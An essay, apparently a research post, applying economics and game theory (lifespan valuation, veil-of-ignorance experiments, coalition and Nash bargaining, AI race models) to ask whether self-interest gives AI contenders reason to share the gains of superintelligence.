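The desire for a longer life is behind an objection in the July 2026 essay against the epilogue of *AI 2040*, that a thousand galaxies could sustain a life a thousand times as long as one galaxy could. Staying alive and thinking takes energy, so lifespan might grow in proportion to it. The essay opposes permanent inequality, but its premise weakens the self-interested case for sharing. If every year is worth as much as the one before, a selfish person's values are linear in resources, and anyone with more than one chance in ten billion of winning everything should prefer that gamble to an equal share among ten billion people.

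*The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), models how long a society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but could kill them all. In his main example, each year of running the AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction. Dividing the growth rate by the risk gives ten, so running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption. Americans value a year of life at around $250,000, about six times what an average person consumes in a year, so running the AI is worthwhile at first. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so at some point they should stop.

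| Gamma | Years to run the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Jones made up the risk figures for illustration, and the results are very sensitive to them. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, society should not switch the AI on at any of these gammas. The large difference between gammas of 1 and 2 appears in other models too. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a model in which the danger increases with consumption, and finds that if gamma is above 1, society should tolerate very little risk of extinction however fast the economy would grow.

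The reason is that utility has a ceiling. If being dead counts as 0 and a year of average American life today counts as 6, then at a gamma of 2 a year of infinite consumption counts as only 7. To get it, a person should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of immediate death. Extra years are not subject to this ceiling, because they multiply the value of a life instead of adding luxuries to each year. If future years count fully, living twice as long at the same standard is twice as good. In Jones's model, medical advances that halve the death rate therefore raise the acceptable risk of extinction from 4 per cent to 25 per cent or more. He gives these figures in *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute.

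Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives a more extreme example. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them an average of 1,400 years. Launching it would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it immediately killed everyone was below 97 per cent. In this calculation, the thousandth year is worth as much as the first. If the value of future years falls by 3 per cent annually, a rate Bostrom also considers, the limit drops to about 44 per cent.

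Discounting has a much greater effect on the comparison between one galaxy and a thousand. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 32.6 present years and eternal life is worth 33.3, which is about 2 per cent more. A far lower rate has the same effect over longer periods. If a year's delay reduces value by one part in a billion, eternal life is worth a billion present years. An equal share could support 10²⁷ years of human life, so the rest of the universe would add practically nothing.

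The risk of dying reduces the value of distant years just as discounting would, even for a selfish person who sees no reason to discount because a toothache in a thousand years will hurt as much as one tomorrow. Someone whose annual risk of death stays at a young adult's level can expect to live another 1,400 years, whether they own one star or a billion galaxies. To use up an equal share of resources in a single life, they would need to lower that risk to around 10⁻²⁷.

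Backup copies could help a person survive accidents, if it is possible to store a mind and restart it. Suppose that each storage site has a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed in a century, and that the survivors replace any lost sites when the century ends. With ten independent sites, the chance of losing all of them in the same century is 10⁻²⁰. Maintaining these sites would take few resources, so someone with an equal share could be about as safe in this way as the owner of everything. The remaining danger would come from events that could destroy every site at once, such as a war with other owners. More resources might protect against these events, but an agreement not to fight might also do so.

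Even a person who didn't discount the future and faced no danger might not value each extra billion years of life equally. Someone with a human memory would forget almost all of a life that long. They could keep repeating the same pleasures, or change so much that the person alive at the end had almost nothing in common with the one who made the choice. If people care about their future selves partly because of shared memories and plans, they have less self-interested reason to care about the very distant future.

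Suppose a person who is certain to live for a billion years can exchange this for a one-in-a-million chance of living 10¹⁶ years, with death today if they lose. If all years are equally valuable, the gamble has ten times the expected value of the certain billion years. Most people would probably refuse it, which suggests that they do not value years linearly. A defender of the linear view can answer that people have poor intuitions about such large numbers, and that each additional year would be as enjoyable as any of the first billion. Neither argument settles the matter, but the linear view requires a person to accept near-certain death for a tiny chance of a lifespan that few can imagine wanting.

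With a thousand times the energy, a person could run a thousand copies of themselves at once, which together would have a thousand years of experience every year. Whether this serves the person's self-interest depends on whether the copies' experiences count as their own. If all the copies live through exactly the same day, it is unclear what the second one adds. If they lead different lives, they begin to resemble children or close relatives, and wanting more of them looks less like self-interest than like a wish for the universe to contain more people of a certain kind.

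The first few thousand years of extra life strengthen the case for guaranteeing everyone a share. Someone who gets nothing might die at 80, while someone with a tiny guaranteed share could pay for the medicine and energy to live for millennia. Extra life keeps strengthening the case until a person has as many years as they can value, and weakens it only if that point never comes.

### Rank, power and causes

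Some selfish wants are insatiable because they concern a person's position relative to others. If everyone receives a galaxy, nobody becomes richer than their neighbour. A person who cares only about being the richest gets nothing from an equal share and should gamble on any chance of winning. A person who mainly fears being looked down on has less reason to gamble, because an equal division would remove that fear. A contest in which one winner took everything would also remove it, because everybody else would be equally poor.

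People may compete over some things more than others. According to DailyGood's *Chasing the dream*, a reposted press article about Layard's ideas, people compete over income but not over leisure. If long life is more like leisure, status would be a smaller obstacle to sharing years of life than to sharing wealth. A single press article is thin evidence, though, and neighbours could well compete over lifespan once money could buy centuries of life.

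The desire for power over other people is harder to satisfy by sharing, because one person's power over another reduces the other's control over their own life. Someone who wants to rule gains nothing from a guarantee that everybody will be free. But many people seek power only to stop others from ruling them. A reliable guarantee of freedom could give them that protection, so they could give up the power without losing what they wanted it for.

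Altruistic and ideological goals can also be linear in resources. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible will value the billionth galaxy as much as the first, because it can support as many people. Someone who wants the whole universe to follow one religion may care even more about the last galaxy than about the first, since the goal is incomplete without it. Such goals can lead a contender to refuse an equal share for reasons that aren't prudential, unless people with these goals can trade with one another.

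Most people have mixed motives. Suppose that an equal share would fully satisfy someone's personal wants, and that owning everything would also advance a cause that matters to them as much as those wants do. The whole universe is then worth about twice as much to them as an equal share, so they should gamble on winning it all if their chance of success is above one half. If the cause matters nine times as much as their personal wants, they should gamble if their chance is above one in ten. A small number of people strongly committed to a cause could therefore have reason to race even if most people would gladly share.

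### Governments, companies and their leaders

None of the gamma estimates above comes from heads of government or the founders of AI companies, and organisations will probably behave differently from households. A company's shareholders often own many other shares, so they want it to take risks that would be reckless for someone with all their savings in one place. They also cannot lose more than they invested. Both facts push companies towards valuing resources linearly. But spreading investments would protect shareholders much less if one company could take control of nearly everything and make the rest of their portfolios worthless. A shareholder with stakes in all the main contenders would already be partly insured, unlike a founder whose fortune is in one company.

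By a similar argument, a government that acted for its citizens would be about as risk averse over a contest for superintelligence as they are. When a dam fails, the cost is spread over millions of taxpayers and is small for each of them, so a government can reasonably choose the project with the best average return. Defeat in a contest for superintelligence would harm all its citizens at once, leaving nobody else in the country to share the loss.

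Leaders' personal stakes may differ from those of the people they represent. Suppose a ruler values winning everything at 1, losing at 0 and staying safely in office under a sharing agreement at 0.8. The ruler should share unless the chance of winning is above 80 per cent. If the ruler would probably lose office under the agreement, its value might fall to 0.2, and gambling would be better at any chance of winning above 20 per cent. The ruler could value extra galaxies equally in both cases. Leaders of governments and companies have also often taken large risks and succeeded, so they may be bolder than average or too confident of succeeding again.

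Jones's model implies that with a gamma of 1 or more, rich people should be less willing than poor people to risk their lives for higher consumption, because they already have most of what consumption can offer. A billionaire with a gamma of 2 who cared only about personal comfort would have almost nothing to gain from a dangerous race. If they raced anyway, their motive would more likely be longer life, status, power, a cause, or fear of what a rival would do after winning. Someone who wants to rule would gain little from being guaranteed a galaxy. But someone who races out of fear would benefit from an agreement that reliably stopped every rival from taking control, even if they got only an equal share.

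## From insuring oneself to insuring everyone

The fear of losing a contest for the universe gives an egoist a reason to secure a share of it for themselves, but not for a stranger. A mutual insurance club admits new members because they pay premiums. In a deal between two powers, the equivalent of a premium is each side's promise to hand over part of the prize if it wins. A farmer in Bolivia could make the same promise, but nobody would offer a share in return, because the farmer has no chance of winning.

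The prudential argument therefore needs another step to support a guarantee for everyone. One proposal relies on people not knowing where they will end up. Another starts from the absence of any insurance for sale against this kind of loss, and a third from the advantages of a coalition that includes everyone.

### Choosing without knowing one's place

The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that an impartial observer should judge a society as if they had an equal chance of being anyone in it. An observer who maximises expected utility will then prefer the society with the highest average utility, because their expected utility equals that average. If people benefit less from extra resources the more they already have, dividing a fixed total equally gives the highest average utility.

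A floor may provide almost as much benefit as equal shares, depending on gamma. A floor that costs 1 per cent of a prize of 10³⁰ would give each of ten billion people a hundredth of an equal share. For an observer with a gamma of 0.5, this floor provides only 10 per cent of the benefit of equal shares. That rises to 90 per cent with a gamma of 1 and to practically 100 per cent with a gamma of 2. An observer with a gamma of 2 would still prefer equal shares but would gain almost nothing by insisting on them.

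In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls assumed that the parties do not even know how likely they are to occupy each position. He argued that they would choose the arrangement whose worst position is best, a rule known as maximin. Applied to society, it becomes the difference principle, which allows inequality only if it benefits the worst-off. For a fixed total, this again means equal shares. But suppose one arrangement gives everybody 10²⁰ units, while another gives one person half as much and everybody else 10²⁵. Harsanyi's observer, with logarithmic utility, would choose the second, while someone following maximin would choose the first. With ten billion people, an observer concerned only with risk would need a gamma above about 34 to choose the first, and an infinite gamma to make the same choice as maximin in every such case.

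Neither thought experiment gives a real contender a selfish reason to share. The head of a leading AI laboratory knows who they are and roughly how far ahead they are. The choice they would have made without knowing this may matter morally, but it does not change what is in their interest now.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock relied on uncertainty that people really have. Their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent* considers people choosing a constitution that will govern many later decisions. Since nobody can foresee which side of each decision they will be on, even selfish people have reason to accept rules that protect the losers. Requiring more people to consent reduces the harm a person can suffer from decisions they oppose, but it also makes agreement slower and harder to reach, so Buchanan and Tullock weigh one against the other. Forethought raises the same difficulty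 about collective deals over the future, because each additional party has to be consulted and can hold out for better terms.

Buchanan and Tullock start from unanimity at the constitutional stage, which guarantees only that everyone with a veto prefers the agreement to having none. A contender with logarithmic utility and a 90 per cent chance of winning a prize of 10²⁰ would veto equal shares among ten billion people, since they would accept equal shares only if their chance of winning were below 50 per cent. But they would accept a floor that cost 1 per cent of the prize. Real constitutional bargaining therefore favours a floor, or shares that reflect the odds. The argument also works best when today's winner could lose later. A contest for a decisive strategic advantage might happen only once, and some of the contenders already have a good idea of how it will end.

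### What people choose in the laboratory

Experimenters have tested how people choose when they actually do not know their place. In *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) asked whether groups behind a veil of ignorance would agree unanimously on a principle for distributing income, and whether they would pick the difference principle, which maximises the lowest income. According to *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?* (Hörisch 2008), no group picked it. The most popular principle was to maximise average income while guaranteeing a floor.

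People might prefer a floor because they fear being poor themselves or because they care about whoever turns out to be poor. Hörisch designed an experiment to separate the two motives. She asked 167 students at the University of Mannheim to divide 12 units of money between a rich position, which started with all of it, and a poor one, which started with nothing. Each unit lost half its value when a student moved it, so making the positions equal required moving 8 units, which left 4 in each.

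Some students knew that they held the rich position and another student held the poor one. Others decided how much money to move before a random draw assigned them one position and another student the other. A third version used the same draw, but nobody held the other position or received its money. In that version, a student's only possible reason to move money was caution about their own income. The table shows the average number of units students moved.

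| Situation | All | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student knows they are rich, another student is poor | 1.61 | 0.76 | 2.37 |
| Student may be rich or poor, nobody else affected | 3.07 | 2.72 | 3.69 |
| Student may be rich or poor, another student gets the other position | 3.48 | 2.81 | 5.00 |

Insurance alone can account for nearly nine-tenths of the 3.48 units that students transferred behind the veil. The presence of another person barely changed the men's average, but it raised the women's by 1.3 units, more than chance would easily explain. In the journal version, published under the same title and her new name, Schildberg-Hörisch (2010) concluded that many people want more equality for its own sake as well as for insurance.

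Moving each unit was expensive, and only 13.7 per cent of the students behind the veil moved the 8 units needed for complete equality. Other experiments give very different figures. Hörisch cites two in which about a fifth of people chose in line with the difference principle, one by Curtis in which 52 per cent did, and one by Mitchell and colleagues in which between 65 and 83 per cent did, though their decisions were unpaid.

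Her design also shows how people who don't know which position they will get can insure others by insuring themselves. A student who moves money to the poor position for their own protection also protects whoever ends up there. This works only because the student might be that person. Students who knew they were rich moved less than half as much money.

Durante, Putterman and van der Weele (2013), in *Preferences for Redistribution and Perception of Fairness*, ran a larger experiment with 336 students at Brown University, in groups of 21. They offered payoffs from $0.11 to $100, in proportion to American pre-tax incomes, and asked each student to choose a tax rate whose proceeds would be shared equally among everyone. The payoffs depended on chance, average income where the student grew up, a quiz, or Tetris. Students first chose as outsiders whose own pay did not depend on redistribution,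 and then as participants who did not yet know their rank. In 7 of the 16 sessions, they could choose again after learning it.

When chance decided incomes, outsiders set an average tax of 49 per cent, and participants behind the veil set one about five points higher. The gap is consistent with a modest insurance motive on top of a substantial concern for fairness. But fairness counted for much less when the students' own money was at stake. In a statistical model by Durante and his co-authors, students put 81 per cent of the weight on their own income, 15 per cent on the risk to that income, 3 per cent on the lowest earner's income and 1 per cent on the group's total. The average student would give up about 2 per cent of their expected pay to reduce their own risk by a tenth, but only 0.4 per cent to reduce inequality by a tenth.

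Students who expected a high rank wanted little redistribution. Those who thought they would come first or second out of twenty chose an average tax of 3.3 per cent, compared with 76.4 per cent among those who expected to be in the bottom three. Once students knew their ranks, the top half chose 20.7 per cent and the bottom half 83.1 per cent. About half had predicted a better rank than they achieved, and fewer than a third had predicted a worse one. When setting taxes as outsiders, students chose lower rates if incomes depended on the quiz or on Tetris than if they depended on chance.

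The founder of a leading AI company may well expect to win and believe they have earned it, and both attitudes made the students less willing to share. Choices over at most $100, like other small gambles, are a poor guide to choices over galaxies, so the weight of 15 per cent on risk could be far too low. But someone who already knew they were ahead would still know it if the prize were larger.

### Why nobody sells this insurance

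An ordinary insurer collects premiums from many people and pays the few who suffer a loss. If one party took control of nearly everything, almost all the policyholders would claim at once, and the insurer's own shares, bonds and buildings would be worthless or in the winner's hands. Only the winner could pay the claims. Diversifying one's investments has a similar weakness. Bostrom and colleagues note that it is especially hard to hedge against an upheaval in which people violate contracts and property rights on a large scale.

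Private claims might not survive the transition. The essay *on owning galaxies* doubts that they would. A commenter on the essay argues that money could keep its value because company owners and policymakers have an interest in keeping the existing order, and nobody would have time to replace it during a fast transition.

Even if the commenter is right, contracts would cover only some cases. Forethought compares several ways governments might allocate the stars. If they auction them, two people can deposit money with a third party now, agreeing that one of them will get it all if the auction takes place. If governments give the stars away, present wealth may be tiny compared with the gift, so the two people would have to pledge property they do not yet own. Courts in most common-law countries generally will not enforce a transfer of income from a contract that does not yet exist. If governments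 forbid owners to transfer their stars, no private contract can redistribute them.

Because private insurance is unavailable, wealthy people have a reason to want a political scheme that binds every possible winner in advance. But such a scheme need not protect everyone. The governments of the leading countries could insure one another, and perhaps their own citizens, without including anyone else.

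### How large a coalition

Members of a small group of beneficiaries cannot be sure of staying in it, since companies push out their founders and rulers purge their officials. They therefore have a selfish reason to want a guarantee that does not depend on membership. With logarithmic utility, the 1 per cent floor is worth its cost to any insider who has more than about one chance in 4,000 of ending up outside, just as it is to a contender who might lose. Insiders might prefer a cheaper fund that covers only expelled insiders, but the people who expelled them would decide who qualified. A rule that covers every human being would leave those people less discretion.

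Universal membership also makes negotiation easier, because the parties don't have to argue about which groups to include. If the floor uses 1 per cent of the prize, leaving out nine people in every ten would save only 0.9 per cent of the prize, which may not be worth the argument.

Another reason to include everyone is that exclusion may be hard to stop once it has begun. Suppose 100 people divide a prize equally, can expel members by majority vote, and all know who is strongest. Fifty-one of them could expel the rest, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same. Members who think ahead will want to stop at a size where no further expulsion will follow. A group of two is safe because neither member is a majority, but in a group of three, two can expel the third and then stop. Four are safe because the weakest of any three would refuse to help expel the fourth, knowing that they would be next.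 The same reasoning makes 8, 16, 32 and 64 safe. Foresight therefore limits the expulsions but does not prevent them, because 64 of the original 100 can expel the other 36, knowing that they will go no further.

Risk aversion protects the group better if members are unsure of their own places. With logarithmic utility and a prize of 10²⁰, cutting the group from 100 members to 64 raises each survivor's share by 56 per cent. A member should vote for the cut only if their own risk of being among the 36 removed is below about 1.1 per cent. But the strongest members may be certain that they will survive, in which case they have no such reason for restraint.

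The political scientist William Riker gave a general reason to expect exclusion in his 1962 book *The Theory of Political Coalitions*. When a coalition takes a fixed prize from everybody else, each member beyond the number it needs to win only reduces the others' shares. Riker predicted that people would form the smallest coalition they believed could win, and recruit extra members only if they were unsure how many they needed.

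Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, whose work Bostrom and his co-authors cite, apply related reasoning to rulers. A ruler who depends on a few generals and officials can buy their loyalty with private rewards. Private rewards divided among millions of supporters would be too small to win anyone over, so a ruler who needs that many does better to provide public goods, such as roads and fair courts. On this account, rulers share broadly because they need broad support, which they might no longer need if labour and policing were automated.

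The temptation to exclude people is much greater under equal shares than under a floor. Suppose that 1,000 insiders could seize a prize of 10³⁰ for themselves, and that a failed attempt would leave them with only the fallback. If the alternative is an equal division among ten billion people, success would make each insider ten million times richer, and with logarithmic utility they should accept up to a 26 per cent risk of failure. If the alternative is to keep 99 per cent and spend the rest on a floor, they should try to abolish the floor only if the risk is below about one in 6,000. Even a slight danger of resistance could therefore protect a floor. If there were no danger, however, an insider who cared about nobody else would abolish the floor to keep the remaining 1 per cent.

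### When the odds are unequal

The mathematician John Nash proposed a standard way to predict how two people will divide a gain. Each side expects some level of utility if negotiations fail. Nash showed that if a division meets a few conditions, such as wasting nothing and giving identical parties identical terms, it must be the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains above those levels.

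Forethought's contest between two powers provides an example, with a prize of 10,000 units, a fallback of 1 and logarithmic utility on both sides. If the stronger side has a probability *p* of winning, it expects *p* ln 10,000 without a deal, and the weaker side expects (1 − *p*) ln 10,000. The Nash bargain gives the stronger side the amount *x* that maximises

*(ln x − p ln 10,000) × (ln(10,000 − x) − (1 − p) ln 10,000)*.

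| Stronger side's chance of winning | Stronger side gets | Weaker side gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.60 | 5,940 | 4,060 |
| 0.80 | 7,850 | 2,150 |
| 0.90 | 8,850 | 1,150 |
| 0.95 | 9,380 | 620 |
| 0.99 | 9,850 | 150 |

Under Nash's rule, a party with an 80 per cent chance of winning gets about 78 per cent of the prize. The weaker side does slightly better than its odds because the stronger side will give up a little to remove its remaining risk. But the weaker side still gets far less than the 4,200 or so units it would get from an even split of the surplus, because the side that needs the deal more has to give up more to get it. The weaker side values its chance in the contest the same as a guaranteed 6.3 units, so the bargain makes it about 340 times better off, while the stronger side becomes only five times better off.

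Bargaining therefore gives unequal shares to parties with unequal odds. Forethought argues more generally that agreements among people who are equally ignorant of their positions tend to promote everyone's welfare, while agreements among people who know their positions reflect what each could get without a deal. In this example, a party with one chance in a thousand would receive about 22 units. A villager with no chance would receive only the fallback, because the stronger side could already count on the whole prize.

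The result for the villager is very different if no deal can go ahead without them. If a villager with no chance of winning joins a bargain between contenders whose chances are 80 and 20 per cent, and all three must agree, Nash's rule gives the contenders about 6,840 and 1,770 units and the villager about 1,380. The villager gets nearly 14 per cent of the prize only because a refusal would send the contenders back to a contest that both want to avoid. In practice, the contenders can sign without the villager and share the 1,380 units between themselves. Requiring unanimous consent would protect the powerless, but the contenders would have to grant that requirement, and the prudential argument gives them no reason to.

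People who cannot win may still affect who does. Suppose that the workers, voters or suppliers in one country could raise its chance of victory from 75 to 80 per cent by cooperating. With the same prize and logarithmic utility, a ruler who expected to own the winnings should be willing to promise the group up to 44 per cent of the prize in return. The share is so large because giving up 44 per cent of a fortune would reduce the ruler's utility much less than losing nearly all of it. A single villager could not make such a demand, and even a large group would need to act together, convince the ruler that it might refuse, and obtain a promise that would last after its help was no longer needed.

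The prudential case for stability also doesn't apply equally to rich and poor. Bostrom and his co-authors distinguish an upheaval that works like a lottery, in which wealthier people hold more tickets, from one in which everyone draws someone else's position from an urn. The urn would make the poorest better off on average, at the expense of the elite. To protect their own interests, poor people need a guaranteed minimum, because an agreement that only preserved present wealth would give them little.

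Self-interest gives people with power reason to support, at most, a universal floor, meaning a minimum share of resources for everyone. They have this reason only if they might need the floor themselves, or if the people it covers could help or obstruct them. Equal shares would require those with good odds to give up far more than insurance is worth to them, unless they are very risk-averse (have a high gamma). For a secure winner who neither needs nor fears a stranger and could never end up in the stranger's place, any reason to provide even a floor has to be moral.

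## How sharing changes the incentive to race

A hurried race could destroy the prize, for example if the winner builds an AI that nobody can control. The insurance argument leaves out this risk because it assumes the prize will exist whoever wins. If an agreement to share makes the contenders hurry less, it raises the chance that there will be anything to divide. That benefits everyone who would have died in such a catastrophe, including the eventual winner.

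### What rivals spend to win

In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock analysed contests in which each rival's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. Suppose that *n* identical, risk-neutral rivals (with a gamma of 0) compete for a prize worth *V*. Under an agreement, the winner gets a fraction *s* of it and all *n* rivals split the rest equally. A rival who spends *x*, while the others spend *y* between them, can expect

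*sV × x/(x + y) + (1 − s)V/n − x*.

Another unit of effort raises the chance of winning by *y/(x + y)²*, so a rival keeps spending until *sV* times that amount has fallen to 1. Since the rivals are identical, *y* is *(n − 1)x*, and each of them spends

*x = sV(n − 1)/n²*.

The part of the prize that everyone splits does not affect effort, because nobody can gain or lose it by trying harder. Sharing half of the prize therefore halves the effort.

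When two rivals compete for a prize of 100 and the winner takes everything, each spends 25. Each has an even chance of winning, so each expects to win 50 and is left with 25 after costs. If they agree to split half of the prize equally and compete only for the rest, each spends 12.5 and is left with 37.5. Ten rivals without an agreement would spend a total of 90 competing for the same prize.

Effort falls by the same amount if the shared half goes to the rest of humanity, but the agreement then leaves the rivals worse off. Each would spend 12.5 for an even chance of winning 50, for a net gain of 12.5 on average, compared with 25 without the agreement. Saving effort is therefore enough reason for contenders to share with one another, but they gain from sharing with outsiders only if something else, such as a lower risk of catastrophe, makes up for the loss.

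A promise by one side can slow both. Suppose only the first rival promises to hand over half of the prize if it wins. It now gets 50 by winning and nothing by losing, while the second rival gets 100 by winning and 50 by losing. Winning is therefore worth 50 more than losing for both, and both cut their spending to 12.5. But the second rival is left with 62.5 on average and the first with only 12.5, so the promise slows the race at the expense of the side that makes it. Forethought suggests that the United States could reduce other countries' felt need to race by credibly committing to share the benefits and respect their sovereignty. The calculation supports this if the other countries believe the promise, but it also shows why a government would want something in return.

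A universal floor that uses 1 per cent of the prize reduces risk-neutral rivals' spending on the race by only 1 per cent. Risk-averse rivals respond far more, because their effort depends on the difference in utility between winning and losing. Suppose utility is logarithmic and the prize is 10³⁰ times the fallback, which is all a loser gets without a floor. If the floor divides 1 per cent of the prize equally among ten billion people, each loser gets 10¹⁸ times the fallback. The gap between winner and loser then shrinks from thirty tenfold increases to about twelve, so the difference in utility falls by 60 per cent. Effort falls by the same proportion if each unit of it reduces a contender's utility by a fixed amount.

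### Cutting corners

Effort in Tullock's contest is merely wasteful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models rivals who can also get ahead by being careless. Each of several teams has a skill at building AI, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster.

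A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*. Armstrong and his co-authors call *e* enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind which team succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), or full safety if that number is above 1. Other formulas apply when teams know more. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster when μ is 1, the value at which the greatest possible advantage in skill helps a team as much as abandoning all precautions.

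| Teams | What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Nobody's skill | 50% | 0% |
| Two | Only its own skill | 67% | 56% |
| Two | Everyone's skill | 67% | 42% |
| Five | Nobody's skill | 80% | 60% |
| Five | Only its own skill | 83% | 72% |
| Five | Everyone's skill | 83% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every row. More rivals usually increase it. The one exception is when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than carelessness. Extra teams then make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

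Information about skill is dangerous because teams can use it to work out when carelessness would help them. A team that knows it is weak will cut corners on safety to have any chance of winning, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind will cut them to stay in front. When everyone's skill is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, so halving enmity halves the lead at which the leader will be completely safe.

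Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Dividing the proceeds, which they do not model, would also reduce it, because enmity is the difference in value between winning and losing, divided by the difference between winning and disaster. Suppose a contender values winning everything at 1, losing at 0.2 and disaster at 0, so enmity is 0.8. An agreement that made winning worth 0.95 and losing worth 0.9 would lower enmity to about 0.05. In their model, with two teams, a μ of 1 and neither team knowing its own or the other's skill, the chance of disaster would fall from 37.5 per cent to zero.

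Wealth can remove only the enmity that comes from fear of ending up with little. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* speculates that the heads of the leading AI companies keep racing because each considers himself a lesser evil than his rivals, a motive that would remain even if each were guaranteed a galaxy.

### Recent models of the AI race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, numerically models a race between three companies. Each decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable during the takeoff, the period between AI that automates AI engineering and AI that outperforms human experts in every field. Arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. The companies keep the other half whoever wins. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys everything for all three.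 Going slower gives safety research more time to reduce the danger.

Gan reports what happens when arriving early counts half as much towards winning, or not at all. He does not include prize-sharing, but in his equations, splitting half or all of the prize equally would have the same effect on the companies' choices.

| Arrangement | Length of the takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes the whole prize | 18 months | 75% |
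| Companies split half of the prize equally | 29 months | 49% |
| Companies split the whole prize equally | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule sets the same pace for all | 69 months | 6% |

Companies that split everything still go faster than they would under a common rule, because each counts only a third of the danger its own haste creates, while the other two bear the rest. Sharing still reduces the risk here at least as much as a demanding safety requirement would. If every company had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety instead of 5 per cent, they would put a larger share of the remainder into the race, and the risk would fall only to 54 per cent.

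Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and uses them as an illustration, not an estimate. He also sets the strength of the contest so that the companies spend half of their computing power on the race, so the model is not evidence that the prize is what drives them. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, making the prize independent of speed closes 69 per cent of the gap between racing and a common rule, compared with 91 per cent in the main case. Both figures are lower if Gan first makes each company count all the danger it creates.

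Governments face a similar choice in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that nobody has yet peer-reviewed. Two states each decide whether to race, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if they win, or to pause until development is safe. A safe victory is worth 1, and a state that loses safely gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe is worth −*C*. If the two states are evenly matched and fairly certain about what it takes to build superintelligence, each should pause alongside a pausing rival when *C* is at least

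*2.59W − 1*.

If the loser gets nothing, *W* is 1, and a state wants to pause alongside the other only if *C* is at least 1.59. A catastrophe then has to be much worse than total defeat. If the loser gets half as much as the winner, a *C* of 0.29 is enough. Pausing while the other side races takes a much higher *C*, 8.9 in the first case and 3.9 in the second. Sharing lowers both thresholds, but between them each state still wants to pause only if it trusts the other to do so.

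The state that is behind has more to gain from recklessness. If its rival would win four times out of five when both pause, it should join a pause only when *C* is above 3.1, while the leader should join at almost any positive *C*. Guaranteeing the loser half of the winner's payoff lowers the weaker state's threshold to 1.1. People seem to behave similarly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. An agreement meant to slow a race should therefore offer the most reassurance to the side that expects to lose, which is also the side with the least bargaining power.

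Rivals may sometimes hold back without sharing anything. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. Equally advanced firms may both pause if their systems are not too far ahead of safety research, and the threat of a future race can stop either from breaking the pause. But under some conditions, permanent racing is the only equilibrium. Restraint is easier to sustain when firms care more about the future, so contenders who expected superintelligence to let them live for millennia might need less persuading to hold back.

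### What a safer future is worth to an egoist

A self-interested agent can account for catastrophe by multiplying the value of racing and of sharing by the chance of surviving each. Suppose a contender has an 80 per cent chance of winning and values owning everything at 100, an agreed share at 80, losing at 20 and death at 0. Without any danger, racing is worth 84 and sharing is worth 80, so the contender should race. If racing carries a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe and sharing carries 10 per cent, racing is worth 63 and sharing is worth 72. Sharing would still be the better choice if it lowered the risk only to 21 per cent.

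A contender who values resources linearly gains nothing from insurance, but may still agree to share if doing so makes them safer. With a 60 per cent chance of winning, they would normally refuse an even split with one rival. But if the race also has a 25 per cent chance of killing them, its expected value falls to 45 per cent of the prize. An even split is then better as long as it lowers the risk of death below 10 per cent.

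This effect has a limit, because an agreement cannot raise the chance of survival above 100 per cent. If a race has a 75 per cent chance of killing everyone, an agreement that removes this risk makes sharing four times as attractive as it would be if the risk stayed the same. That increase would not persuade a contender with linear values and a one-in-ten chance of winning to accept one ten-billionth of the universe, because at equal risk that share is worth only a billionth as much to them as racing.

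A floor requires giving away less, but it must still reduce the danger enough to be worthwhile. With a 25 per cent risk, giving away 1 per cent of the prize is worthwhile if survival rises from 75 per cent to about 75.8. If danger is proportional to effort, contenders with linear values would try only 1 per cent less hard, so survival would rise to just 75.25 per cent. Contenders with logarithmic utility and a prize of 10³⁰ would cut their effort by 60 per cent, and the risk would fall to 10 per cent. The safety case for a small floor, like the insurance case, thus depends on whether the contenders are risk averse.

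### When sharing makes matters worse

In these models, effort mostly does harm. In practice, some effort goes into curing diseases and making AI safe, and a contender who keeps less of the gains has less reason to fund either. If 20 countries split all gains equally, a country that spends 10 on research worth 100 gets back 5, so each would prefer to let the others pay, for safety research as much as for anything else. An agreement can reduce this problem by repaying investors before dividing the rest.

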